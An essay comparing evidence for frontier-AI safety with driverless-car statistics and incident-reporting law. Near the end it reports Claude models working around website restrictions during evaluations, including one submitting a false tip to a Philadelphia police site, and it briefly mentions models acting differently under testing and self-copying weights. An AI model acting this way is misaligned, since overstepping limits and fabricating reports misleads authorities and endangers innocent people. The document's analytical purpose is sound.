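An SPI needs a well-constructed claim to test, and some safety researchers doubt that AI developers have any. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for frontier AI have little in common with the established method beyond the name. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. Most work on frontier AI focuses on the decision to release a finished model, and argues that the model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, where safety comes from engineering decisions made throughout development rather than from the absence of crashes in test flights.

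Feakins and colleagues also criticise how this work defines harm. They ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only when it causes thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, the threshold one influential paper uses to limit its analysis. Under such a definition, the failure of ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations would fall outside the safety case, so a developer would have no claim about it to test with an SPI.

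Even where a claim exists, the reasoning behind it can be missing. Feakins and colleagues found a published template that links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Without that argument, nobody can work out which measurement would disprove the claim. In their own example, which covers deceptive models and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they argue separately for the controls during development, at release and afterwards.

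*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the main papers criticised, had already called for research on when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that several papers mention the rest of the life cycle, but say they cover it too thinly. Lee and colleagues have since proposed linking safety claims to live measurements, which addresses the complaint more directly.

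*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* collected the views of people working on the subject and reports that they disagree about whether safety cases will make frontier AI much safer. One critic, Ryan Greenblatt, argues that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, so the objection applies mainly to the version AI developers have adopted.

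The focus on release makes some sense for models with downloadable weights, because the developer loses control of them on release. It is harder to defend for hosted models, which developers can observe and change every day. SPIs would help with hosted models but would answer only half of the critique. Like a clean test result, a low rate of failures in the field is evidence that nobody has found a problem. The developer would still have to explain which design decisions keep the rate low.

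## What large amounts of use can and cannot prove

A long record without failures is better evidence than a short one. A brief calculation shows how much better, and why no fleet can prove much about rare events.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, and each mile carries the same small chance *p* of a death, independently of the others. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a value of *p* would make the record less than 5% likely, that value is hard to believe. The highest believable value therefore satisfies

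(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* independent exposures without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

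That is the easiest case. If the fleet's death rate *λ* is somewhat below the human rate *H*, the distance needed for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

*n* = *λ* [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *λ*)]²

The gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are extremely hard to prove.

| What the fleet has to show about deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
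| No worse than human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion |
| That it is better, if it is really 20% better | 11 billion |
| That it is better, if it is really 5% better | 215 billion |

Driverless Future, a website about automated driving, argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people and so deaths are not independent events. The correction is fair, but there are fewer fatal crashes than deaths, so a fleet would have to drive slightly further to show that it matches the human rate.

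### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, reports that it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
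|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts follow from the reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals follow from the counts, on the assumption that the human figures are exact.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404, and seven with pedestrians instead of 93. Rear-end crashes were only 48% lower, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 of the more serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

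The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to compensate. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar result by another method. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo's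 driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin it was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

### Objections to the comparison

Some of Waymo's advantage comes from empty cars. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 vehicles that Teoh and colleagues counted, so fewer people could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the effect across several companies. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, but the injury figures still include the effect of empty cars.

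The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data on human drivers leave out vehicles that weren't hit. Understanding AI describes one such crash from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. One such crash hardly changes the totals, but this method can miss failures such as stopping in a bad place.

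Other critics object to the use of averages. Koopman considers Waymo's claims overstated and thinks the net effect at scale will take years to learn. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, he warns that a good overall rate can hide concentrated risks, such as negligent driving or a shift of risk from one group to another. Teoh and colleagues view Waymo more favourably, but they also say that crashing less often than humans does not make a deployment "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

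The choice of which human drivers to compare against can even reverse the result. Miller (2026) describes a report by the group Impact NYC, which compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers. It found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a significantly higher rate of serious and fatal ones. Miller says the finding is wrong.

Commentators disagree just as sharply. Zipper (2026) is titled *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, while The Argument published *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. The evidence favours The Argument on injuries on city streets where Waymo now operates, but doubt is justified about deaths and about other companies.

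### What the miles do not show about deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their calculation assumes no deaths over that distance. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital. Waymo may not be to blame, but the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to include this one.

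With one event instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.74. The upper bound is then 4.74 / 271.3 million, or about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles. The human rate is 1.09, so the record is consistent with Waymo's cars having a higher death rate than human drivers, or a much lower one. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical test of deaths, and it reports deaths together with serious injuries.

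If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the human rate, it would have an 87% chance of having no more than two deaths in about 580 million miles. That would be enough to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than the human one. Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles at the end of March, including about 50 million in the preceding three months, as many as in the whole IIHS study. At that pace, it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

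Even then, 1.09 would be a crude benchmark, because it covers the whole country, including freeways, and the rate changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the American death rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994, largely because of better vehicles.

### The surprise rate

A crash rate combines failures that have known triggers with failures that have new ones. Engineers also need to count the new ones separately, because they can fix only the triggers they know about. The surprise rate is the number of failures per mile, or per conversation, caused by a condition nobody has recorded before. If it stays steady as miles or conversations accumulate, many triggers remain unseen.

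A system might have 1,000 triggers that each cause one failure per 100 million miles, or ten failures per million miles in total. After ten million miles, the manufacturer would have seen about 100 failures from about 95 different triggers. If it fixed all of those triggers perfectly, about 905 would remain, and the failure rate would fall only from 10 to about 9 per million miles. This is an extreme case of a heavy tail. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with such a tail, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost more than any company can afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

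A method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates how much of the tail remains. If engineers have recorded *N* failures, and *N*₁ triggers have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next failure comes from an unseen trigger is about

*N*₁ / *N*

To see why, consider a failure picked at random from the record. The chance that its trigger appears nowhere else in the record is *N*₁/*N*. A failure with such a trigger would have surprised someone who had seen only the others.

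Suppose a fleet records 40 failures in two million miles. Low sun caused 14, heavy rain 11, faded lane markings 6 and mud on a camera 3. Six other triggers caused one failure each. Those six are 15% of the 40 failures, which gives an estimate that about 15% of future failures will have triggers nobody has recorded. At 20 failures per million miles, that is about three per million miles, and fixing all ten known triggers would not reduce it. The estimate is rough because it rests on only six single cases.

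The result also depends on how engineers group the failures. The estimate is 100% if they treat every failure as unique and zero if they label them all "perception error". *N*₁/*N* is therefore most useful for following one product over time with fixed categories. Engineers must also notice when a failure doesn't fit any category. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) proposes adding a new triggering condition to the statistical model when the known ones cannot explain the data.

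### Why models accumulate exposure faster

Frontier models accumulate use faster than any car fleet can. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had one conversation a week, a trigger that occurred once in 100 million conversations would come up about nine times a week. OpenAI could in principle work through rare triggers much faster than Waymo can. If a week passed with no harmful conversations, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 300 million on the rate of harmful conversations.

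But the rule assumes that no harm occurred, and a developer usually knows only that it found none. If monitoring detects a share *s* of the harm, the bound becomes 3/(*ns*). With a detection rate of one in 1,000, the clean week would count as only 900,000 conversations, and the bound would be one in 300,000. At that rate, 3,000 people a week could have harmful conversations without anyone noticing.

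### New versions restart the count

The rule of three assumes that *p* stays the same, but new software can change it, and the miles driven before a release come from a system no longer in use. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few for statistical comparisons. The pooled miles are reasonable for measuring the effect Waymo has had so far, but they are weaker evidence about its next release. To decide whether a new release is safe, Waymo relies on its safety case rather than the crash record.

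Developers of frontier models replace them every few months and adjust filters and instructions in between. Some evidence from the previous model may still apply to the new one. If 100 million conversations with the previous model were free of some failure, a developer might count them as ten million for the new one. But this discount depends on a judgement about how similar the models are, which can be badly wrong. In OpenAI's study of its own releases, the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half in 11 of 20 categories.

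Restarting the record of use with each new model matters little for common failures, because a popular model can accumulate millions of conversations within days. It matters most for harms that are rare or slow to appear, because the developer may retire the model before it has a useful record.

### Copies of one model fail together

The rule also assumes that exposures are independent. Human drivers make most of their mistakes independently of one another, but vehicles with the same software share its weaknesses. After a Waymo struck a child near a school in January 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, all using the same generation of driving system.

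A shared failure can also affect a whole fleet at once. In early April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI. Two months earlier, the company had announced more than 118 million driverless miles. Nobody could have inferred the risk of a citywide stoppage from that total, because cars that can all fail together are closer to one test of that risk than to thousands.

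Users of a model also repeat each other, so 10,000 students who ask for help with the same assignment do not give the developer 10,000 independent tests. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* measures how alike the cases within a group are. Suppose a million conversations fall into 1,000 groups of 1,000, with *ρ* = 0.1. The divisor is about 101, so the million conversations are equivalent to about 9,900 independent ones. After a clean record, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about three in 10,000 instead of three in a million.

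### Harms too rare or too late to count

Suppose a government would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that AI models help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. To show by counting attacks that the risk is this low, it would need about 3,000 years without one. Three years without an attack give an upper bound of about one per year, which is 1,000 times the accepted limit. The billions of harmless conversations in those years add almost no evidence, because the risk depends on a few people with the intention and skill to cause such harm.

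Waymo can partly avoid this problem by grouping deaths with serious injuries. The two have many of the same causes, so a low rate of serious injury is some evidence of a low rate of death. The argument is much weaker for AI, because a low rate of rude or false answers is little evidence that a model couldn't help a competent biologist make a weapon.

Harm is even harder to count when it is delayed. A flaw that a coding agent leaves in an industrial control system might cause an accident years later, after several newer models have replaced the one that wrote it. Until then, the developer has no accident to record.

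Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show that self-driving cars are safe through test driving alone, and they recommended simulation, focused testing and pilot studies. AI developers likewise have to assess catastrophic risks through tests of dangerous abilities, deliberate attacks on the safeguards and arguments about design, even though some models behave differently when they detect a test. Data from use can still help by revealing attempts that a safeguard stopped.

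### No agreed unit and no human benchmark

Waymo's comparison works because the mile is a widely accepted measure of driving. AI use has no such unit. A developer could count messages, conversations, users, completed tasks or hours of an agent's work, and each gives a different failure rate. If a new model does in one long task what used to take ten short ones, failures per task may rise even though users are no worse off.

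Dividing by the wrong quantity can also mislead. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared reports in the AI Incident Database with autonomous miles driven in California. The number of incidents rose very slightly over time, while incidents per million miles fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. The paper cautions that the incidents came from several jurisdictions but the miles came only from California. This rough calculation was possible for cars because companies had reported their mileage, but outsiders have no regular figures of that kind for chatbots.

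Jang partly makes up for missing exposure data by comparing the mix of crashes instead of their rate. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Researchers could similarly compare the mix of reported harms from different chatbots without knowing how many people use each. This might show that one chatbot has an unusual problem with medical advice, but not whether it is more dangerous overall. Differences in what people report could also distort the result.

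The human benchmark is often missing too. Researchers can compare a model that reads X-rays with radiologists by measuring how often radiologists make mistakes, but someone who discusses suicide with a chatbot might otherwise have turned to a crisis line, a search engine, a friend or nobody. Any of these could be the right comparison for some users, and a developer can make almost any failure rate look good by picking the least demanding one.

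### Finding one conversation in a million

All of these calculations require someone to find the failures. Suppose one conversation in a million is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Ten million conversations contain ten harmful ones. The classifier flags nine of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

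| Arrangement | Flags per ten million conversations | Harmful conversations among them | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 10,009 | 9 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Catches every harmful conversation | 10,010 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Makes a tenth as many false alarms | 1,009 | 9 | 1 in 112 |
| Original, followed by a second classifier that keeps 95% of the harmful flags and 1% of the false ones | about 109 | 8 or 9 | 1 in 13 |

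For rare harms, reducing false alarms therefore helps far more than catching the last few cases. False alarms are a much smaller problem when the harm is more common. In Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations, Claude had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, about two in five of the conversations flagged by the original classifier would be real cases.

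The number of flags is also a poor measure of rare harm. If the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1000% to 0.1001%, the classifier would produce about ten more flags per ten million conversations. Doubling the number of harmful conversations would add about as many. Someone has to review the flags before the developer can tell which of the two happened.

A second stage makes such review practical, and both Anthropic's study and OpenAI's trusted-contact feature include one. But the table's figures depend on the second classifier's errors being independent of the first's. Two classifiers given the same text may both flag a crime novelist as a criminal, and the second would then remove far fewer false alarms.

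Jang's crash study suggests that reviewers can be misled when they rely on someone's written account. Jang used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify crash reports written by the robotaxi companies. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way, apparently because it followed the companies' framing. Of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, it judged 20 too minor for a police report, and in 18 of these the narrative left out the injury. Wording edits that should have made no difference also changed its judgement about 18% of the time. A model that reviews an agent's own summary of its work could make the same kinds of error, so it should see the tool logs as well.

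Random sampling avoids the classifier's biases but finds few rare events. OpenAI's samples of about 700,000 answers suit failures that occur several times per 100,000. If one answer in a million were harmful, a sample of that size would contain none about half the time, and the developer would need three million answers for a 95% chance of including at least one. It can find more harmful answers by sampling more heavily from conversations that the classifier scores as somewhat suspicious than from the rest, and then weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

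The harmful conversations that the classifier misses remain the hardest to find. In this example, they make up one in every ten million of the conversations it does not flag. Developers can estimate the miss rate by sending staged harmful requests through ordinary accounts, but only for kinds of harm their testers have thought of.

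## Reporting incidents to authorities

If a company quietly fixed a serious failure in its product, its competitors would have no reason to look for the same failure in theirs, and no authority could check whether the fix was adequate. Governments have therefore required some incident reports for automated vehicles since 2021 and for frontier models since 2025. The vehicle rules go further, mainly because some cover events in which nobody got hurt.

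### The European duty

The EU's reporting rules for fully automated vehicles are in Part 5 of Annex III to Regulation 2022/1426. The European Commission uses the word "occurrence" for any safety-related situation involving a vehicle with an automated driving system. An occurrence is critical if the system was active during a collision and, as a result, someone needed medical assistance, an airbag deployed in any of the vehicles, or the physical damage exceeded "a certain threshold". Part 5 does not give a figure for that threshold.

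The manufacturer must notify the authorities of critical occurrences "without delay". The notice goes to the authorities that approve vehicle types, to the market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, and to the Commission. All of them must also receive a report within one month on any of the following that the manufacturer needs to remedy:

- a critical occurrence that the manufacturer knows about
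- operation outside the ODD
- failure to reach a minimal risk condition when one was necessary
- a new safety-relevant scenario, if the manufacturer has changed the system to deal with a significant problem that involved unreasonable risk

Only the critical occurrence requires a crash. The Waymo's October 2025 drive onto a freeway it was not qualified to use would have counted as operation outside the ODD even if the vehicles behind it had not crashed. However, the one-month duty applies only to occurrences that need a remedy, so a manufacturer that considers a brief trip outside the ODD harmless might leave it for the yearly report.

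The yearly report goes to the authority that approved the vehicle, which passes it on to the others. It covers everything on the one-month list and adds less urgent matters, such as lost communications, cybersecurity problems, user errors, misuse, tampering and poor maintenance. The manufacturer gives these as totals per hour of operation or per kilometre. It must show that performance in the field is consistent with the assessment made before the vehicle went on sale and that the system still meets the regulation's requirements, and explain how it has dealt with any significant new problem. Later evidence can therefore contradict the original assessment, much as it can contradict a claim with an SPI attached.

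The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 without changing these duties. It replaced a figure in Part 1 of the annex, revised a point in Part 2 about contractors, and added an annex on automated valet parking. The amendment may still affect the number of reports. Manufacturers could previously register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each fully automated type per year in the EU, and the amendment prepares for unlimited numbers of self-parking cars.

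### The UN rules

Reporting has an even larger role in the two UN texts of June 2026. These texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and reports from the field than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting minutes published with the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum. An authority that receives poor reports under these rules would have few fixed test results to use instead.

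According to Sidley's summary of the draft, a manufacturer must have processes to monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to authorities. The vehicle must also carry a data storage system that records the automated system's performance. The manufacturer must make the records retrievable in standard formats and supply the information needed to interpret them. An authority can then examine what happened without relying entirely on the manufacturer's account.

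The reporting templates and the thresholds for critical occurrences are still in draft guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the vote on this guidance could come in March 2027. UN Regulation No. 185 could enter into force on 30 January, so manufacturers may have to start reporting before governments have agreed on how to interpret the reporting categories.

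Some of the definitions also need work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom told the drafting group in October 2026 that the definition of "critical occurrence" was logically inconsistent. The United Kingdom also found missing rows in the reporting templates, undefined units, and two templates that divided a vehicle's damage areas differently. Because of such flaws, two manufacturers could file different reports about identical crashes. The European Commission proposed objective, measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, including thresholds for the change in a vehicle's speed during a crash.

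### The American order

In the United States, the duty to report crashes comes from a Standing General Order that NHTSA first issued in 2021 and most recently amended in 2025. The order applies to the companies it names and covers both automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance. For automated driving, a crash can be reportable if the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that the system handed control to a person just before the impact.

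The EU requires a report only if the system was active at the time of the collision. A fully automated vehicle that also has a manual mode may switch between the two only at a standstill, which limits the scope for avoiding a report by switching the system off just before a crash.

Under the 2025 amendment, companies have five days to report the more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, deploy an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. Previously, they had to report within one day and send an update after ten. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The order also covers crashes that an automated vehicle contributed to without touching anything. It does not cover incidents without a crash, such as a robotaxi leaving its operating area or blocking a fire engine.

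NHTSA is now trying to renew the order's paperwork approval, which federal agencies need to collect information from companies. In March 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending a "currently approved" collection. In a later notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, NHTSA requested "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" one. The new wording suggests that the approval lapsed in between. A lapse matters because American law generally protects people from penalties for ignoring an information request that lacks current approval.

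NHTSA wants to continue the reporting for another three years, with requirements that are less burdensome for companies and focus on safety-critical information. One of the fourteen comments it received on the plan, Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, called mandatory incident reporting "essential to the agency's safety mandate".

The American order is unlikely to become something like the European list soon. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA has begun updating its guidance for automated vehicles, and GlobalAutoRegs lists data monitoring and reporting among the possible chapters, but the guidance is voluntary. The comment period is scheduled to end in July 2027.

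### What AI developers have to report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this category. The duty has applied since August 2025, but developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

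An incident is serious under the Act if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition covers only harm that has already happened, so a model's failed attempt to disable a power station would not qualify.

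The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into numbers. Developers sign it voluntarily, as one way of showing that they comply with the Act. From the time a developer learns that its model was involved, it has

- two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes theft of the model's weights or a model copying its own weights elsewhere
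- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The cybersecurity category extends the duty slightly beyond visible harm, since stolen weights may not have hurt anyone yet. A report should also include data on near misses that seem connected to the incident, but a developer that had near misses and no serious incident would have nothing to report under this part of the code.

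Developers rarely see what users do with a model's answers, so the code also requires signatories to look for incidents in outside sources, such as police reports, news stories and social media. Signatories must also tell users and business customers how to report incidents.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

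- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

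California's law requires a report only when an incident has caused harm, except in cases of deception. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the law would not require a report, but a signatory of the European code would have five days to report the theft.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought its terms close to California's but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

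There appears to be no federal equivalent of California's reporting law. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so developers still have to comply with California's.

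| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Periodic reports | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, vehicles | Collision with injury, airbag deployment or damage above a threshold; other listed events | Without delay; one month for listed events | Approval and market surveillance authorities, Commission | Yes, including operation outside the ODD and failed fallbacks | Yearly, per hour or kilometre | Part 5 requires none |
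| UN rules of 2026, vehicles (No. 185 not yet in force) | Critical and other safety-relevant occurrences | Separate short-term and periodic reports | Authorities in each country that applies the rules | Yes, including failed fallbacks | Yes | Guidance still in draft |
| NHTSA's order, vehicles | Crash with the system in use within the previous 30 seconds | Five days if serious; otherwise the following month | NHTSA | No | Monthly, for lesser crashes | Crash data, with some fields withheld |
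| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious harm; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, national authorities where appropriate | Only if connected to a serious incident | Updated model reports, usually every six months for the most capable models | Incident reports not public by default |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Only certain deception by a model | Summaries of risk from internal use, every three months by default | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
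| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's | No incident rates | Annual report by the state office |

Several deadlines for reporting AI incidents are shorter than the month that European carmakers have to report events without a crash, but they apply to a much narrower set of events. None of the AI rules requires a regular account of how often a model fails in use, while European carmakers have to provide a similar account for their vehicles every year.

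### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed that its Claude models had acted in unintended ways on real websites during testing and internal use. US government agencies ran some of the sites. In most cases, Claude encountered a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

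In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026) and The Business Times (*Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, 2026) covered the case. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A tip that police believed could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and for two months they would have had no reason to suspect that an AI had invented it.

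None of the AI laws clearly required a report. Nobody died or was injured, no infrastructure failed, and the model does not seem to have deceived its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk. New York's law was not in force, and it would probably have led to the same result. NHTSA's order would not have covered a comparable event on the road, because there was no crash.

Two categories in the European list for vehicles fit better. The first is operation outside specified limits, which covers submitting a form if the staff who set up the evaluation had meant Claude to stay off real websites or only read them. The second is failure to reach a safe state when necessary, which covers cases where Claude should have stopped at a restriction but worked around it. Both have a one-month reporting deadline. Anthropic's suspension of internet access might also count as a change made in response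 to a newly found scenario, although the company could argue that a problem with minimal impact did not involve unreasonable risk.

Part 5 does not specify whether that month runs from the occurrence or from its discovery, so it is less clear when the month would have ended. Counted from the false tip, it would have ended in August, when the police still did not know about the tip. Counted from discovery, it could have ended as late as October. Starting the deadline at discovery makes sense because companies cannot report incidents they do not know about, but it gives companies with worse monitoring more time to report. A rule for AI agents could set a separate time limit for detecting incidents, for example by requiring a developer to review all its agents' actions on outside websites within a week.

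It would also matter who receives the report. Vehicle manufacturers report to transport authorities, and under a similar scheme Anthropic might have told an AI regulator while the police remained unaware. The police needed the warning most because only they could disregard the tip. A reporting rule for agents that act on other people's systems should therefore also require notifying the owner of the affected system, probably within days.

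These events happened during evaluations and internal use, whereas the European duty applies to vehicles already in service. NHTSA's order is a better model because it also covers test vehicles on public roads. An evaluation with live internet access is similar to a test drive in traffic, since the people affected have not agreed to take part. An evaluation inside a sealed copy of a website is closer to a drive on a test track, and there is less reason to require reports about it.

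### Why near misses are worth reporting

Near misses are leading indicators of crashes, and there are more of them. GlobalAutoRegs summarises some evidence that the European Commission presented to the UN drafting group in October 2026. Researchers used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of people driving their own cars, so including the near-crashes gave them almost five times as many events to study as the crashes alone.

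In one study, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision 0.832 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance measure would therefore rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This suggests that authorities could define some near misses by simple measurements rather than by the manufacturer's opinion. However, the data came from human drivers, and automated vehicles may get into dangerous situations in other ways.

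Conversations offer no such measurements, but agents are easier to measure because software can record when an agent requests a tool it isn't allowed to use, tries again after a refusal, or changes a system outside its task. An authority could define a near miss as an action that crossed a limit set in advance, whether or not it did damage. The Philadelphia tip would count under that definition, without anyone first having to decide whether it was serious.

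A chat product would need a different arrangement. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day, and four in 100,000 contain self-harm content that its developer forbids, a rate within the range OpenAI has measured for its own models. That is 40,000 failures a day. No authority could read a separate report on each, and the developer could find most of them only by searching private conversations. The European vehicle rules require prompt reports on a few kinds of event and yearly totals for the rest. A developer could similarly report a new type of failure within a month and give the rates of known types once or twice a year.

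### Definitions, exposure and access to data

Reports are comparable only if companies count the same things. "Loss of control of a model" could mean an agent that ignores one instruction or a model that runs on servers its developer cannot reach. California avoids some of the ambiguity by requiring death or injury, but this excludes most events. Developers and authorities could agree on examples for each category, as the UN drafting group is doing for vehicles.

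Authorities also need exposure figures, like the hours or kilometres in the European vehicle reports. AI use has no agreed unit, but a developer could count tasks for agents and conversations for chat products, as long as it also reported the raw numbers and kept the same unit from year to year.

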